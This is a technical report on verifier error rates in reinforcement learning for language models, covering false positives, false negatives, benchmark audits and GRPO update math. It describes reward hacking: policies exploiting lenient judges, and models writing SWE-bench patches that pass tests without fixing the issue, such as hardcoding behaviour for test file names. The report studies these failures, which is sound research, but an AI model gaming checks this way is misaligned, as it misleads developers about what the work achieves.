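# Verifier Error Rates and Their Effects on Reinforcement Learning Outcomes

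## Verifiers, rewards and the two kinds of error

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose answers a computer can check, mostly in mathematics and programming. The model attempts a task several times, a verifier marks each attempt right or wrong, and the training algorithm makes attempts like the accepted ones more likely. The model being trained is called the policy because the algorithm treats it as a probability distribution over answers. Much of the method's appeal is its low cost, since nobody has to grade answers by hand once the verifier exists.

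*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier error, traces the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" to the Tülu 3 training recipe. It attributes the method's popularity to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek-R1's forerunner, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, is a simple example. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since revised), the model's rewards came entirely from rules that compared its final answers with a key, ran its code, and checked that its responses had the required format.

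Gupta and Joshi sort verifiers by what they compare an answer with. An answer checker extracts the final answer and tests whether it equals a reference, using string rules, a numerical tolerance or symbolic algebra. An execution-based checker runs the answer, for example by testing a program with unit tests (short checks of its output on known inputs) or checking a proof in the proof assistant Lean. A model-based verifier is another language model that judges the answer against a reference. All three types make mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of error seen in practice. Rule-based checkers reject right answers because their tests of equivalence are too narrow, and model judges give credit to wrong solutions.

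### From a verdict to an update

The usual training algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. For each task the policy writes a group of answers, or rollouts, often 8 or 16 of them. The verifier gives each rollout a reward of 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if it rejects it. GRPO then computes an advantage for each rollout:

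advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the verifier accepts 2 rollouts out of 8. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each accepted rollout has an advantage of about +1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58. Every token (word or word fragment) is assigned its rollout's advantage, and the update makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable. The advantages don't depend on the scale of the rewards, so they are the same in *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a widely used variant of GRPO that scores answers +1 and −1.

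Two further terms restrain the update. Clipping limits how much the policy can gain by changing a token's probability in one round, and a KL penalty keeps the policy close to a frozen copy of its starting point. Shao and colleagues gave the penalty a small weight, 0.04. Yu and colleagues removed it, arguing that a policy learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from where it began. Whether the penalty is used somewhat affects how much random errors harm a run.

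Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derived the GRPO update for rewards of 0 and 1, leaving out clipping and the KL penalty. If the verifier accepts k of G rollouts, the update for that task points away from the average rejected rollout and towards the average accepted one. The update multiplies the difference between these averages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, √(k(G − k))/G. This factor is 0.5 when the verifier accepts half the rollouts and 0.33 when it accepts one in eight.

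When every rollout in a group gets the same reward, whether all pass or all fail, the factor is zero. Each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the task contributes nothing to the update. If each rollout passes with probability p, this happens with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. Bay and Yearick applied this formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems, using another team's record of how often Llama-3.1-8B solved each problem in 64 attempts. At a group size of 8, about 44% of groups would contribute nothing. In those 64 attempts, the model never solved 4.0% of the problems and always solved 7.2%, and for those a larger group would not help. Yu and colleagues sample further tasks until every group in the batch contains both passes and failures. Adding this filter, the last of several changes, raised their 32-billion-parameter model from 42 to 50 points on the 2024 AIME,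 an American mathematics competition.

A mistaken verdict can move the policy in the wrong direction. If all 8 rollouts on a hard task are wrong and the verifier rejects them all, the group leaves the policy unchanged. If the verifier accepts one by mistake, that rollout gets an advantage of about +2.65, the other seven get about −0.38, and the policy moves towards a wrong answer. On an easy task with 8 right answers, a single mistaken rejection gives a right answer an advantage of about −2.65 and can move the policy away from it. The formula does not account for uncertainty about a verdict. Shao and colleagues acknowledged that all the training methods they compared rely fully on the reward signal, even though nobody can guarantee that it is reliable on very complex tasks.

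### Setting verdicts against the truth

A verifier can err in two ways, by accepting a wrong answer or by rejecting a correct one. The table below compares a hypothetical verifier's verdicts with the truth for 1,000 answers, half of them correct.

| | Right answers (500) | Wrong answers (500) |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepts (reward 1) | True positives: 475 | False positives: 10 |
| Verifier rejects (reward 0) | False negatives: 25 | True negatives: 490 |

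The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, here 10 out of 500, or 2%. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of right answers that it rejects, here 25 out of 500, or 5%. Recall is the share of right answers that it accepts, which is 1 minus the FNR, or 95%. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, here 475 out of 485, or about 98%.

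Youden's index, J, combines the two error rates into one number, recall minus FPR, which is 0.93 in the example. Right answers there receive an average reward of 0.95 and wrong answers 0.02. J is the difference between these averages, so it sets the strength of the learning signal when errors are random. A perfect verifier has a J of 1. A verifier with a J of 0 accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and one with a negative J accepts wrong answers more often than right ones.

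FPR, FNR, recall and J all come from reading down the columns of the table, so they do not depend on how many answers are right in the first place. Precision comes from reading across the top row, and it does. If a share p of the answers is right, then

precision = (p × recall) / (p × recall + (1 − p) × FPR)

Suppose the same verifier checks 1,000 answers to much harder tasks, and only 20 are right. It accepts 19 of the right answers and about 20 (2%) of the 980 wrong ones. Its J is still 0.93, but its precision falls to about 49%, so about half of the answers it rewards are wrong. If one answer in ten were right, precision would be about 84%.

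This matters for GRPO because hard tasks are also the ones on which most groups give no signal. Assume that the policy solves a task 2% of the time and that attempts and errors are independent. With a perfect verifier, about 15% of groups of 8 would contain an accepted rollout. With the verifier above, about 27% would, and nearly all of the increase would come from accepted wrong answers. To someone who sees only the rewards, this would look like an improvement, because more tasks would appear to give a learning signal.

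Solve rates within a single training set, Big-Math, cluster at both extremes with a broad spread between, so a verifier with fixed error rates would have high precision on some problems and very low precision on others. Precision also rises during training if the policy improves, because more of its answers are correct, even when the verifier stays the same. Precision measured on easy problems, or on a strong model's answers, is therefore a poor estimate of precision at the start of training on hard problems. FPR and recall carry over better, provided they do not vary with difficulty.

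### What counts as a right answer

Every number in the table depends on what counts as correct, which the designer of the training run has to decide. Gupta and Joshi define the true reward as the one the designer intends. In most studies that means a correct final answer. A correct answer reached through faulty steps is a false positive only if the reasoning is meant to count as well.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI study that trained models to score mathematical solutions, treats a right answer with incorrect reasoning as a false positive of final-answer grading. In one experiment, Lightman and colleagues trained small scoring models on the same solutions, labelled either by checking the final answer or by a large model trained on human judgments of each step. The scoring models trained on the large model's labels were noticeably better at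 picking out solutions with correct answers. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to better treatment of solutions that reach the correct answer by bad reasoning. They did not train a policy against either kind of scoring model.

A verifier's precision can depend heavily on whether it is measured against correct final answers or sound reasoning. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined rollouts that had reached the correct answer and found faulty reasoning in between 20% and 40% of them across three open models of between 1.7 and 70 billion parameters. When they trained one of the models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with an ordinary final-answer reward, its accuracy rose steadily while the flawed share of its correct rollouts stayed at around 30%. A checker with a precision of nearly 100% on final answers would thus have a precision of about 70% on sound reasoning. The 70% is uncertain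 because another language model, Qwen3-32B, decided which reasoning was faulty. Several of the other judges that Ding and colleagues tested were overcritical, objecting to details like unsimplified fractions.

The same difficulty arises in programming. A common way to find false positives in a test suite is to run the accepted programs through a larger suite and count the ones that fail. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, audited 2,821 records of such failures and could confirm only 47.57% as wrong programs. A program might also fail the larger suite because an added test was defective or used an input that the task did not allow, or because the test run timed out. Zhang's estimate started at 68.84% and fell each time the audit accounted for another such reason. Counting every failure on the larger suite as a false positive would have roughly doubled the confirmed total.

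### Random, systematic and exploitable errors

Two verifiers with the same error rates can affect training very differently, depending on which answers they get wrong. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) distinguish random errors from systematic ones. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct. It is systematic if it also depends on some other property of the task or the answer, and so recurs whenever that property does.

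Verifier errors can be random or systematic. A systematic error depends on some feature of the response beyond whether it is correct, as when a teacher marks "0.5" wrong because the answer key has "1/2". That teacher's students will soon learn to write fractions, and a policy can likewise learn to trigger or avoid a systematic error, so the FPR and FNR may shift during training. Random errors are like those of a scanner that misreads one answer sheet in fifty, whatever is written on it. A policy can't learn to influence them, so both rates stay constant. The two rates need not be equal. A verifier that rejects 20% of right answers and accepts 1% of wrong ones, in each case by pure chance, still makes only random errors.

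A rule-based checker makes no random errors, since it always returns the same verdict on the same answer. Researchers simulate random error in experiments by flipping verdicts with a fixed probability. This simplification is a fair approximation when a verifier's mistakes are spread over so many unrelated properties of the answers that no property recurs often enough for the policy to respond to it.

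The property that sets off a systematic error is its trigger. Some triggers belong to the task, such as a wrong entry in an answer key, and the policy does not choose its tasks. Others belong to the answer, so the policy may be able to produce them. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. For example, suppose a judge accepts any answer that opens with a certain phrase. On a hard task, 1 wrong rollout out of 8 begins that way, the judge accepts only that one, and it receives the advantage of +2.65 calculated above. The phrase becomes more common in the next round, more wrong answers pass, and the FPR rises. If the policy never writes the phrase, the same flaw has no effect on training. An average error rate measured beforehand would not distinguish the two cases.

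Egashira and colleagues measure how verifier errors affect a policy by tracking the oracle reward, which is the average reward that a fully correct verifier would give to the policy's answers. The reward from the verifier in use is not a reliable measure, because it rises both when the policy improves and when the policy finds a way to get wrong answers accepted. They compare each run with a clean run, trained on correct verdicts, and identify three ways a run can fall short. In a delay, the oracle reward lags behind the clean run but eventually reaches a similar level. In a plateau, it rises and then stalls below the clean run. In a collapse, it falls during training, sometimes to almost zero.

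Their own experiments used sums of decimal numbers and models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They chose this setting because the correct verdict is always available. Most other evidence is nearly as narrow. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that train a policy, 44 use a model from the Qwen family, and few go beyond 32 billion parameters. Telling a delay from a plateau also depends on how long a run lasts. A developer who stops at a fixed number of steps may see the same shortfall in either case, and only further training would show whether the policy would catch up.

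## How often verifiers in use are wrong, and in which direction

Cai and colleagues described rule-based checkers as too strict and model judges as too lenient, and many measured error rates fit this pattern. There are clear exceptions, including a model-based verifier that rejects more than a third of correct answers. The rates are hard to compare because some studies count answers, others count tasks, and each study has its own standard of correctness.

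### Answer checkers

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used rule-based checkers on answers that a 32-billion-parameter open model gave to problems from four mathematical training sets. GPT-4o judged whether each answer matched the reference answer. Two people who labelled 1,000 examples from the wider study agreed closely with GPT-4o. This comparison cannot detect errors in the reference answers themselves.

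At least about 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were right, but the checkers rejected between 5% and 22% of the right answers. The strictest checker, which mostly compares strings, accepted an average of 86% of right answers across the four sets. The other two can interpret LaTeX, the notation models use for formulas, and averaged 92% and 93%. On a set of general science questions, where answers take more varied forms, the checkers accepted between 35% and 58% of right answers, but at least 98% of the answers they accepted were still right.

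At a given precision and recall, a checker's FPR depends on the share of answers that are right, so a precision of 99% does not imply an FPR of 1%. On the hardest of the four sets for these checkers, the Hugging Face checker had a precision of 98.8% and a recall of 87.7%. Its FPR would be about 1% if half of the answers were right, but about 4% if 80% were. Estimating the FNR from an audit of rejected answers also requires knowing the share of all answers that are right. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected answers in which 38.5% were right. For a checker that accepts no wrong answers, that corresponds to an FNR of about 16% if 80% of all answers are right, and about 63% if half are.

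A checker's settings can matter as much as its design. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, for example by adding a full stop. Any rejection of such a rewrite is an error, so the test needs no human or model to label answers. Four checker configurations accepted 53.8%, 79.9%, 87.3% and 95.2% of the rewrites. The two lowest figures come from the same library, Math-Verify, run with two different settings for finding the answer in the text. Those two settings gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the rewrites.

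Xin scored each configuration only on the kinds of rewrite it was meant to handle, so the four percentages cover somewhat different sets. About 2,000 of the reference answers were synthetic, and excluding them narrows the range to 57.5% to 88.3%. The configuration that accepted 87.3% never rejected a rewrite. It returned no verdict on the remaining 12.7%, which would become false negatives in a training run that gives a missing verdict a reward of 0.

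That same configuration produced the only false positives in Xin's test of answers that were off by one. It accepted all of them when the reference was 10,000 or more and none when it was smaller, because it tolerates a relative difference of 0.01%. Its overall acceptance rate, 16.0% of 1,287 such answers, is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour on either small or large numbers.

Xin's percentages don't estimate recall in training, because models produce some kinds of rewrite more often than others. Math-Verify accepted 79.9% of the rewrites with its default settings. It is also the Hugging Face checker that accepted 88% to 95% of right answers in Huang and colleagues' mathematical tests.

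### Test suites

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 tasks from real Python projects. In each task, a model writes a patch (a set of code changes) to resolve a reported issue, and tests determine whether the patch passes. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 write patches meant to pass the tests for 49 of these tasks without resolving the issues. On 11 of the 49 tasks (22.4%), at least one passing patch behaved differently from the developers' fix when Rajan ran both. One such patch set its encryption variables only for the exact file names in the test.

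A newer attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, succeeded more often, on an average of 57.8% of tasks over three runs. Both attackers saw the first 30 lines of the real fix, which a policy in training would not see. Without those lines, Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 32.0% of tasks. A patch can also differ from the developers' fix and still be valid. When only differences on inputs described in the issue are counted, the rates fall to 8.2% for the older attacker and 21.8% for the newer one.

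Rajan lowered the audit's figure from 28.6% in the first version to 22.4% in the current one after finding that the attacker had reproduced the real fix on three tasks. Gupta and Joshi's review still quotes a figure close to the old one. In R2E-Gym, a collection of similar tasks for training, Sonnet 4 found wrong patches that passed for between 2 and 4 of 16 tasks.

These figures are shares of tasks on which a determined attacker can succeed. They are not false positive rates, and they do not measure how often a model that is trying to solve the task gets a wrong patch accepted. Rajan studied that question using patches that had passed their tests and entered the training data of SWE-agent-LM-32B, a coding model. Among 873 patches whose text differed from the reference fix, two model reviewers both judged 6.4% to be wrong, and at least one judged 10.5% wrong. In two other training sets, the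 share was 5.4% and 2.3%. No person checked these labels.

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) also looked at ordinary attempts, namely passing patches from three coding tools on SWE-bench Verified. Removing the incorrect patches lowered the tools' success rate by an average of 4.5 percentage points.

These estimates depend heavily on how strict the second check is. On DeepSWE, a newer coding benchmark, Rajan confirmed that only 12 of 1,344 passing patches were wrong, or 0.9%. TestJack, another audit that Rajan cites, refuted 43.5% of passing attempts on the same benchmark with extra generated tests that the reference solution passes. The two audits used different models and attempts, and Rajan's count is a lower bound because several reviewers had to agree that a patch was wrong. Some of TestJack's tests may also require behaviour that the task didn't specify.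 Even so, the gap is too wide for a confident estimate of these test suites' precision.

Test suites also reject correct solutions. According to Rajan, OpenAI audited 138 difficult SWE-bench Verified tasks and found that the tests for at least 59.4% of them do this. That is at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or about 16%. The 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, because the audit covered difficult tasks, and tasks look more difficult when their tests reject correct solutions.

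OpenAI estimated that about 30% of tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a later benchmark, were broken. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired or removed 480 of the original 731 tasks. Neither number separates tests that were too strict from tests that were too lenient. After the repairs, Rajan's attacker still got a wrong patch past the tests on 23 of 100 sampled tasks.

Good tests can also reject correct solutions because of faults in the software that runs them. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) describes a research team that built its own system for running SWE-bench tests and tried it on patches known to be correct. The system rejected 23 of the first 50. Training on those 23 tasks without this check would have given every correct solution a reward of 0.

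Verifiers can have low error rates in both directions. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) reports a verifier for scientific command-line tasks that rejected two of 100 results that human annotators judged valid and accepted two of 100 that they judged invalid. Because the samples are small, a 95% confidence interval for each error rate runs from about 0.6% to 7%.

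### Model judges

The clearest evidence that judges are lenient comes from MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems. Gupta and Joshi report that Cai and colleagues found a language model judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, while a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones. J was about 0.50 for the judge and 0.90 for the checker.

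Other judges err mostly by rejecting right answers. Huang and colleagues gave several small models a reference answer and asked whether the policy's answer was equivalent to it. The smallest reasoning model, with 1.5 billion parameters, rejected between 22% and 28% of right answers, compared with 5% to 12% for the Hugging Face rules. Between 95% and 99% of the answers it accepted were right. A different 1.5-billion-parameter model, trained as a verifier, rejected 2% to 4% of right answers, and at least 98% of the answers it accepted were right.

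Judges look less reliable on answers that rules have not accepted, which are the cases where designers most want them. When Huang and colleagues tested models only on answers that the Hugging Face rules had not accepted, one general model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, averaged 66% precision, meaning that about a third of the answers it accepted were wrong.

A reward model, which gives each answer a score, becomes a verifier once a designer sets a cut-off for acceptance. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026) estimate the error rates of such models to correct for them during training. Gupta and Joshi report that the reward model AceMath-7B-RM accepted 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. The wrong answers in that test were artificial, and a policy's own mistakes may be harder to spot. A different cut-off would reduce one kind of error and increase the other.

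Rubric judges grade an answer against a list of written criteria, often in fields where no single answer is correct. Gupta and Joshi cite Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), who found that a weak judge wrongly credited 10.3% of unmet criteria on medical questions and missed 6.8% of met ones. On science questions, the rates were 19.8% and 4.4%. The study measured these errors against the verdicts of a panel of stronger models, which may share some of the judge's mistakes. Another study in Gupta and Joshi's review found that nine leading judges together provided only about as much information as two independent ones.

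The table lists the main figures. Those for Cai, El Mansouri and Mahmoud are taken from Gupta and Joshi, and the OpenAI figure is taken from Rajan.

| Verifier | Sample and standard of truth | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three rule-based checkers, mathematics (Huang and colleagues) | One model's answers; GPT-4o labels | About 1% or less of accepted answers | 5–22% |
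| The same checkers, general science (Huang and colleagues) | One model's answers; GPT-4o labels | 0–2% of accepted answers | 42–65% |
| Four checker configurations (Xin) | Rewritten reference answers; truth known by construction | Off-by-one answers: 0% for three, 16.0% for one | 5–46%, including missing verdicts |
| Rule-based checker, MATH-500 (Cai and colleagues) | Benchmark answers | 0% | 10.4% |
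| SWE-bench Verified tests (Rajan) | Attacks on 49 tasks; comparison with developers' fix | Possible on 22.4% or 57.8% of tasks, depending on attacker | Not measured |
| SWE-bench Verified tests (OpenAI) | 138 difficult tasks; OpenAI's audit | Not given | Happens on at least 59.4% of tasks |
| Tests behind one coding model's training data (Rajan) | 873 accepted patches; model reviewers | 6.4–10.5% of accepted patches | Not measured |
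| Scientific command-line verifier (*Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains*) | 200 constructed cases; human labels | 2% | 2% |
| Language model judge, MATH-500 (Cai and colleagues) | Benchmark answers | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| Small reasoning model as judge, mathematics (Huang and colleagues) | One model's answers; GPT-4o labels | 1–5% of accepted answers | 22–28% |
| AceMath-7B-RM reward model (El Mansouri and colleagues) | Calibration set with artificial wrong answers | 2.0% | 39.2% |
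| Weak rubric judge (Mahmoud and colleagues) | Medical and science criteria; panel of stronger models | 10.3% and 19.8% of unmet criteria | 6.8% and 4.4% of met criteria |

### What decides the direction

Gupta and Joshi argue that the direction of a verifier's errors depends more on what it checks and who built it than on whether it is a set of rules, a test suite or a model. Rules that compare an answer with a reference tend to reject correct answers, because a correct answer can take forms the designer didn't anticipate, while a wrong answer rarely matches by accident. Rules that check only a stand-in for the real goal tend to accept answers that don't meet that goal. In one logic benchmark, models are supposed to find a general rule, but the checker tests only the labels they predict, so it also accepts a list of labels with no rule.

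Test suites show that the type of verifier is a poor guide to the direction of its errors. A suite can fail to test the behaviour described in the issue and also require a detail that the issue never mentions. It would then accept some wrong patches and reject some correct ones, which is how Rajan and OpenAI could both find serious faults in the same benchmark.

The evidence that it matters who writes the tests comes mainly from Rajan's attempt to repair weak test suites. A language model wrote new tests, and of the 105 that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed the developers' own fix. Gupta and Joshi contrast this with the leniency of the original suites. But Rajan had asked the model for tests that would make a particular wrong patch fail, which itself favours strictness, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of having a model write the tests.

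The review's account fits more of the evidence than the division between rules and judges, but neither reliably predicts the direction of a verifier's errors. Cai and colleagues' judge and Huang and colleagues' small reasoning model both assessed mathematical answers, yet the judge mostly erred by accepting wrong answers and the reasoning model by rejecting correct ones. A developer needs to measure the verifier's false positive and false negative rates under the settings the training run will use.

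A verifier that is much more likely to reject a right answer than to accept a wrong one can still make more false positives than false negatives if few of the answers are right. At AceMath-7B-RM's error rates, checking 1,000 answers, 20 of them right, would produce about 8 false negatives and 20 false positives. At those rates, false positives outnumber false negatives whenever fewer than about 5% of the answers are right.

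### Why the rates may not hold in training

Gupta and Joshi point out that almost all of these rates were measured on fixed sets of answers, whereas a policy's answers keep changing during training.

The rates may shift partly because a stronger policy solves different problems. Huang and colleagues found that the Hugging Face checker had lower recall on answers from stronger models, averaging 92% for those that write long chains of reasoning. They attribute this to complex problems that only the stronger models solve and whose answers the checker's rules handle badly. A policy that improves during training could raise the FNR in the same way, or lower it by learning to write answers in a format the checker accepts.

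The other reason is that training rewards any answer that passes. The error rate Rajan measured more than doubled when a stronger model attacked the same tests, and a policy may likewise find errors during training that did not appear in its early answers. Huang and colleagues trained a judge to be more accurate on fixed answers, but their policy also later learned to fool it. Gupta and Joshi suggest that fixed-set audits may understate how often a policy produces exploitable false positives, but note that nobody has measured this directly in reinforcement learning.

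## How random errors change the policy update

Random errors are the simplest kind to analyse, because their rates stay the same whatever the policy writes. In GRPO they weaken the average push towards right answers but don't reverse it as long as J is above zero. How much they weaken it depends on J, which of the two errors is more common, and how often the policy already solves the task.

### From error rates to advantages

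Let an answer's correctness be 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The verifier accepts a right answer with probability 1 − FNR and a wrong one with probability FPR. Since J is 1 − FNR − FPR, one formula covers both cases:

average reward = FPR + J × correctness

GRPO then subtracts the group's mean reward. Let p be the probability that the policy's answer to this task is wrong. In a large group the mean is FPR + J(1 − p), so the FPR cancels, leaving these average differences from the mean:

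- right answers: Jp
- wrong answers: −J(1 − p)

With a perfect verifier, the two values would be p and −(1 − p). Random errors multiply both by J and change nothing else. The FPR drops out because it acts like a bonus that every answer has the same chance of getting, so it doesn't favor any answer over another.

Suppose a verifier has an FPR of 0.1 and an FNR of 0.2, so J is 0.7, and the policy solves the task 40% of the time. The mean reward is 0.38. Right answers average 0.80, which is 0.42 above the mean, and wrong answers average 0.10, which is 0.28 below it.

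Some variants of GRPO, including Dr. GRPO, do not divide by the standard deviation. El Mansouri and colleagues proved that random errors in Dr. GRPO multiply the average gradient (the direction and size of the update) by exactly J.

The same factor appears in older work on agents that play games or control machines. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2018) studies rewards that flip at random, with separate rates for good rewards recorded as bad and bad rewards recorded as good. These rates correspond to the FNR and the FPR, and J is 1 minus their sum. The paper shows that (reward − FPR)/J equals the true reward on average, so an agent that learns from this corrected reward can still find the best policy, although it needs more data.

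For Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action, Wang and colleagues proved that the number of samples needed grows by a factor of at most the order of 1/J², or about 4 when J is 0.5 and about 11 when J is 0.3. J is squared because detecting a difference half as large against the same background noise takes four times as many samples. Their result does not cover GRPO, but the same reasoning applies to any batch of rollouts. Random errors shrink the average push in proportion to J and make it harder to distinguish from chance.

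### Dividing by the standard deviation

Standard GRPO divides each reward's difference from the mean by σ, the standard deviation of the rewards. The average advantage of a right answer is then J/σ higher than that of a wrong one. Random errors change σ as well as J, because σ is calculated from the rewards the verifier gives. If the verifier accepts a share q of answers, σ is √(q(1 − q)).

The variance, σ², has three parts:

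σ² = J²p(1 − p) + (1 − p) × FNR(1 − FNR) + p × FPR(1 − FPR)

The first part of the variance comes from real differences between right and wrong answers, and the other two come from the verifier's errors. In the example above, the three parts are 0.118, 0.064 and 0.054, so only half of the variance reflects correctness. GRPO scales the total variance to 1 regardless of its source, so when errors contribute a larger share, less of the advantage depends on whether the answer is right.

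In the example, σ is about 0.485, so the gap is 0.7/0.485, or 1.44. A perfect verifier would give a gap of 2.04. The noisy gap is 71% of the clean one, which is close to J. The two figures can differ widely on tasks that the policy almost always or almost never solves.

### An equation for the share of wrong answers

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, used this gap to work out how p changes during training. In the simplest version, each task has one kind of right answer and one kind of wrong answer:

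dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

Here dp/dt is the change in p per training step, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. J/σ is the advantage gap just described. The factor p(1 − p) appears twice for two reasons. GRPO learns by comparing right answers with wrong ones, so it learns little when almost all answers are right or almost all are wrong. Also, a given change in the policy's parameters moves a probability less when that probability is already close to 0 or 1.

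Everything on the right-hand side except J is positive or zero, so the sign of J decides the direction:

- **J above 0:** p falls towards 0, and the policy ends up answering correctly.
- **J equal to 0:** the average update is zero. Individual updates are not, so p drifts by chance.
- **J below 0:** p rises towards 1, and training makes the policy worse.

A verifier with an FPR of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.5, for example, has a J of −0.1. Swapping its verdicts would make J positive, but a developer would first have to discover that J was negative.

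For positive J, Rad and colleagues summarize the result as "rate, not fate", meaning that random errors change how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up. In the abstract of the version accepted at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, they write a little more cautiously that noise "primarily rescales convergence time".

The full equation allows several kinds of right and wrong answers to each task, and it multiplies the speed by a factor that is larger when the policy concentrates on a few of them. When J is positive, the right answer that was most common at the start gradually displaces the other right answers, while the remaining wrong answers spread out more evenly. A perfect verifier produces the same pattern, so this loss of variety among right answers is not a sign of verifier error.

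Clipping makes little difference to these results. Rad and colleagues show that if each update is small enough, the policy never reaches the clipping limits, so the average direction stays the same. Larger updates can reach those limits, which makes the equation less exact.

### How much slower learning becomes

Rad and colleagues write that training takes roughly twice as many steps when J is 0.5. However, the accompanying formula in their January 2026 preprint makes the ratio of noisy to clean training speed proportional to 1/J, which, taken literally, would make noisy training faster. The equation on their project page implies a ratio of J, but it leaves out the effect of errors on σ.

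Dividing the full equation for a noisy verifier by the one for a perfect verifier, at the same p, gives the correct ratio:

noisy speed / clean speed = J × σ(clean) / σ(noisy)

Here σ(clean) is √(p(1 − p)). El Mansouri and colleagues derived the same ratio for the GRPO gradient. The ratio also equals the correlation between the verdicts and the answers' correctness, so when J is positive, it is below 1 unless the verifier is perfect.

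A verifier with an FPR and an FNR of 0.25 each has a J of 0.5. When 50% of the policy's answers are correct, learning is exactly half as fast as with a perfect verifier. It is about 2.8 times slower when 13% are correct and about 3.1 times slower when 90% are. According to the equation, going from 13% to 90% correct takes about 2.3 times as many steps as with a perfect verifier, and going from 13% to 99% takes about 4.4 times as many. These and later worked figures are this report's own calculations unless a source is named.

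These figures assume groups so large that the mean and standard deviation match their true values. In groups of eight, the same verifier slows learning by a factor of 2.3 when 87% of answers are wrong, 2.0 when half are, and 2.4 when 10% are. "Roughly twice" is therefore a fair rule for a J of 0.5 and groups of this size, although the preprint's formula does not support it.

Rad and colleagues find that, late in training with a perfect verifier, p shrinks in proportion to 1/t², where t is the number of steps. Any random false negatives slow this to 1/t, because the verifier still rejects some right answers when the policy makes almost no mistakes. These rejections keep σ well above zero, so a rare wrong answer no longer stands out.

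That contrast holds only while most groups still contain a wrong answer. Once p is well below 1 in 8, most groups of eight contain none, so a perfect verifier gives no signal on them and the clean run also slows to 1/t. The slowdown from a verifier with 25% errors of each kind then levels off at a factor of about 2.6 instead of growing without limit.

### Why the two errors cost different amounts at the same J

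A one-point increase in FPR lowers J as much as a one-point increase in FNR, but the two have different effects on σ. For example, a strict verifier that accepts no wrong answers and rejects 70% of right ones has a J of 0.3, as does a lenient verifier that accepts every right answer and 70% of wrong ones.

On a task where 87% of the policy's answers are wrong, the strict verifier accepts only 3.9% of all answers, so σ is 0.19. The lenient verifier accepts 73.9%, so σ is 0.44. Dividing 0.3 by these values gives gaps of 1.55 and 0.68, which makes the push towards right answers about 2.3 times stronger with the strict verifier. The strict verifier accepts only right answers, and GRPO gives them large advantages because acceptance is rare. Most of the answers that the lenient verifier accepts are wrong.

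The order reverses on easy tasks. When only 10% of answers are wrong, the lenient verifier rejects 3% of answers, all of them wrong, and those rejections carry large negative advantages. The strict verifier rejects 73% of answers, most of them correct. The table gives the average advantage gap in each case. These figures are our own calculations, and none of the papers reports them.

| Share of answers wrong | Group size | Perfect verifier | Strict (FPR 0, FNR 0.7) | Lenient (FPR 0.7, FNR 0) |
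|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87% | Very large | 2.97 | 1.55 | 0.68 |
| 50% | Very large | 2.00 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 10% | Very large | 3.33 | 0.68 | 1.76 |
| 87% | 8 | 2.25 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 8 | 1.86 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 10% | 8 | 2.33 | 0.60 | 0.76 |

With groups of eight, the strict verifier's lead on the hard task shrinks from a factor of 2.3 to about 1.25. The strict verifier rejects every answer in about 73% of these groups, so they contribute nothing to the update, while the lenient verifier gives uniform rewards in only about 9%. When a group of eight contains both verdicts, the standard deviation of its rewards is also at least 0.33, so dividing by it enlarges the advantages less than dividing by 0.19 would. In groups of two, the difference between the verifiers disappears.

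The comparison would change again if training discarded uniform groups and sampled replacements, as DAPO does. If every task were as hard as this one, the push per retained group would be about 4.2 times stronger with the strict verifier than with the lenient one, but the policy would have to generate about 3.7 groups for each one retained, against 1.1 with the lenient verifier. Which verifier is better would then depend on whether generating answers or updating the policy uses more compute.

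Removing the division by σ, as Dr. GRPO does, makes the average push equal for both verifiers. The lenient verifier is still worse on hard tasks because its rewards vary more, so each update contains more chance variation for the same average push.

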